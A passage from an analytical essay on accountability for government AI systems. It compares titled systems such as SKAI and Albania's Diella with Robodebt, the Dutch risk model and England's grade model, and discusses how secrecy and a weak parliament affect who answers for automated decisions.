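| UAE National AI System | None | Advises; extent unclear | None | None | None |
| AI Steve | None | Would have guided votes | Endacott | Voters | Lost the election |
| VIC | None | Would have guided a mayor | Miller | Election officials and voters | Lost the election |
| SKAI | A vote, probably invalid | Prepares recommendations; effect of vote unclear | None | None | None |
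| Robodebt | None | Calculated debts | Ministers and department heads, by office | Courts, Royal Commission and others | Compensation from the state; penalties for a few officials |
| Dutch risk model | None | Selected people for checks | Finance ministers, by office | Parliament, courts and privacy regulator | Resignations; fines on the tax authority |
| England's grade model | None | Set many exam grades | Williamson and Collier, by office | Parliament and prime minister | Two officials left |

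The systems with titles led to hardly any sanctions, but this doesn't mean that titles protect people from punishment. Most of these systems had little to do, and none is known to have done harm on the scale of Robodebt. The three systems that did serious harm had no titles, so there is no real case yet of a forum deciding whom to punish for a harmful public decision made by a titled machine.

SKAI would probably be the most revealing case for human accountability if something went wrong, because its owner says it has a vote but has not named anyone who answers for it.

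However, the table also shows that identifying the responsible minister does not guarantee accountability. The ministers were known in England and Australia, yet Williamson kept his post and no Australian minister lost theirs while Robodebt was running. The Dutch cabinet fell because parliament had investigated the scandal and was ready to act on what it found.

### What the title changes and what it does not

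If the government only changed Diella's title to "Tender Assistant", software that scored bids would still misread Company A's certificates, and it could repeat the mistake in 40 hospitals at once. Human committees make mistakes too, but they would be unlikely to all make the same one on the same day. This risk comes from automation rather than the title, and the remedy is to test the system and check exclusions by hand.

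Company A would also still have trouble finding out what had happened, because AKSHI would hold the instructions and the logs. That problem comes from secrecy, which doesn't require an avatar. Australian officials kept the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman without one. But secrecy does make a title more useful to a government. While nobody outside knows what Diella does, Rama can present it as the end of corruption in one speech and as a tool that "does not make decisions" in another. Lutfi Dervishi, a political scientist, warned in Arab News that manipulated data could make Diella "legitimize old corruption with new software". That could also happen with a Tender Assistant, but fewer people would have been told to trust it.

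Parliament's weakness would remain too. Rama answers for Diella mainly to a parliament that his own party controls, and this would protect him just as well if the software had no title. The opinion article in European Western Balkans overstates the problem when it describes Albania's checks and balances as largely non-existent. For example, Rama failed to overturn the suspension of his deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku. Tirana Times' *Deputy Prime Minister Resuspended By Court Ruling* (2026) reports that this put the governing majority under new pressure to act on the prosecutors' requests.

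However, the new name would take away the excuse that "the minister" had decided, because nobody would mistake an order signed by "Tender Assistant" for a minister's. The opposition could also spend its time in parliament on contracts. The decree's one clear benefit, making Rama responsible by name, does not depend on the title. The title therefore weakens accountability without being needed for that benefit, even if it does less damage than secret software or an obedient parliament.

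The harm would grow if Diella ever started scoring bids. An accountant on the hospital's committee might readily tell her director that the Tender Assistant had missed two certificates, but hesitate to report that the minister was wrong.
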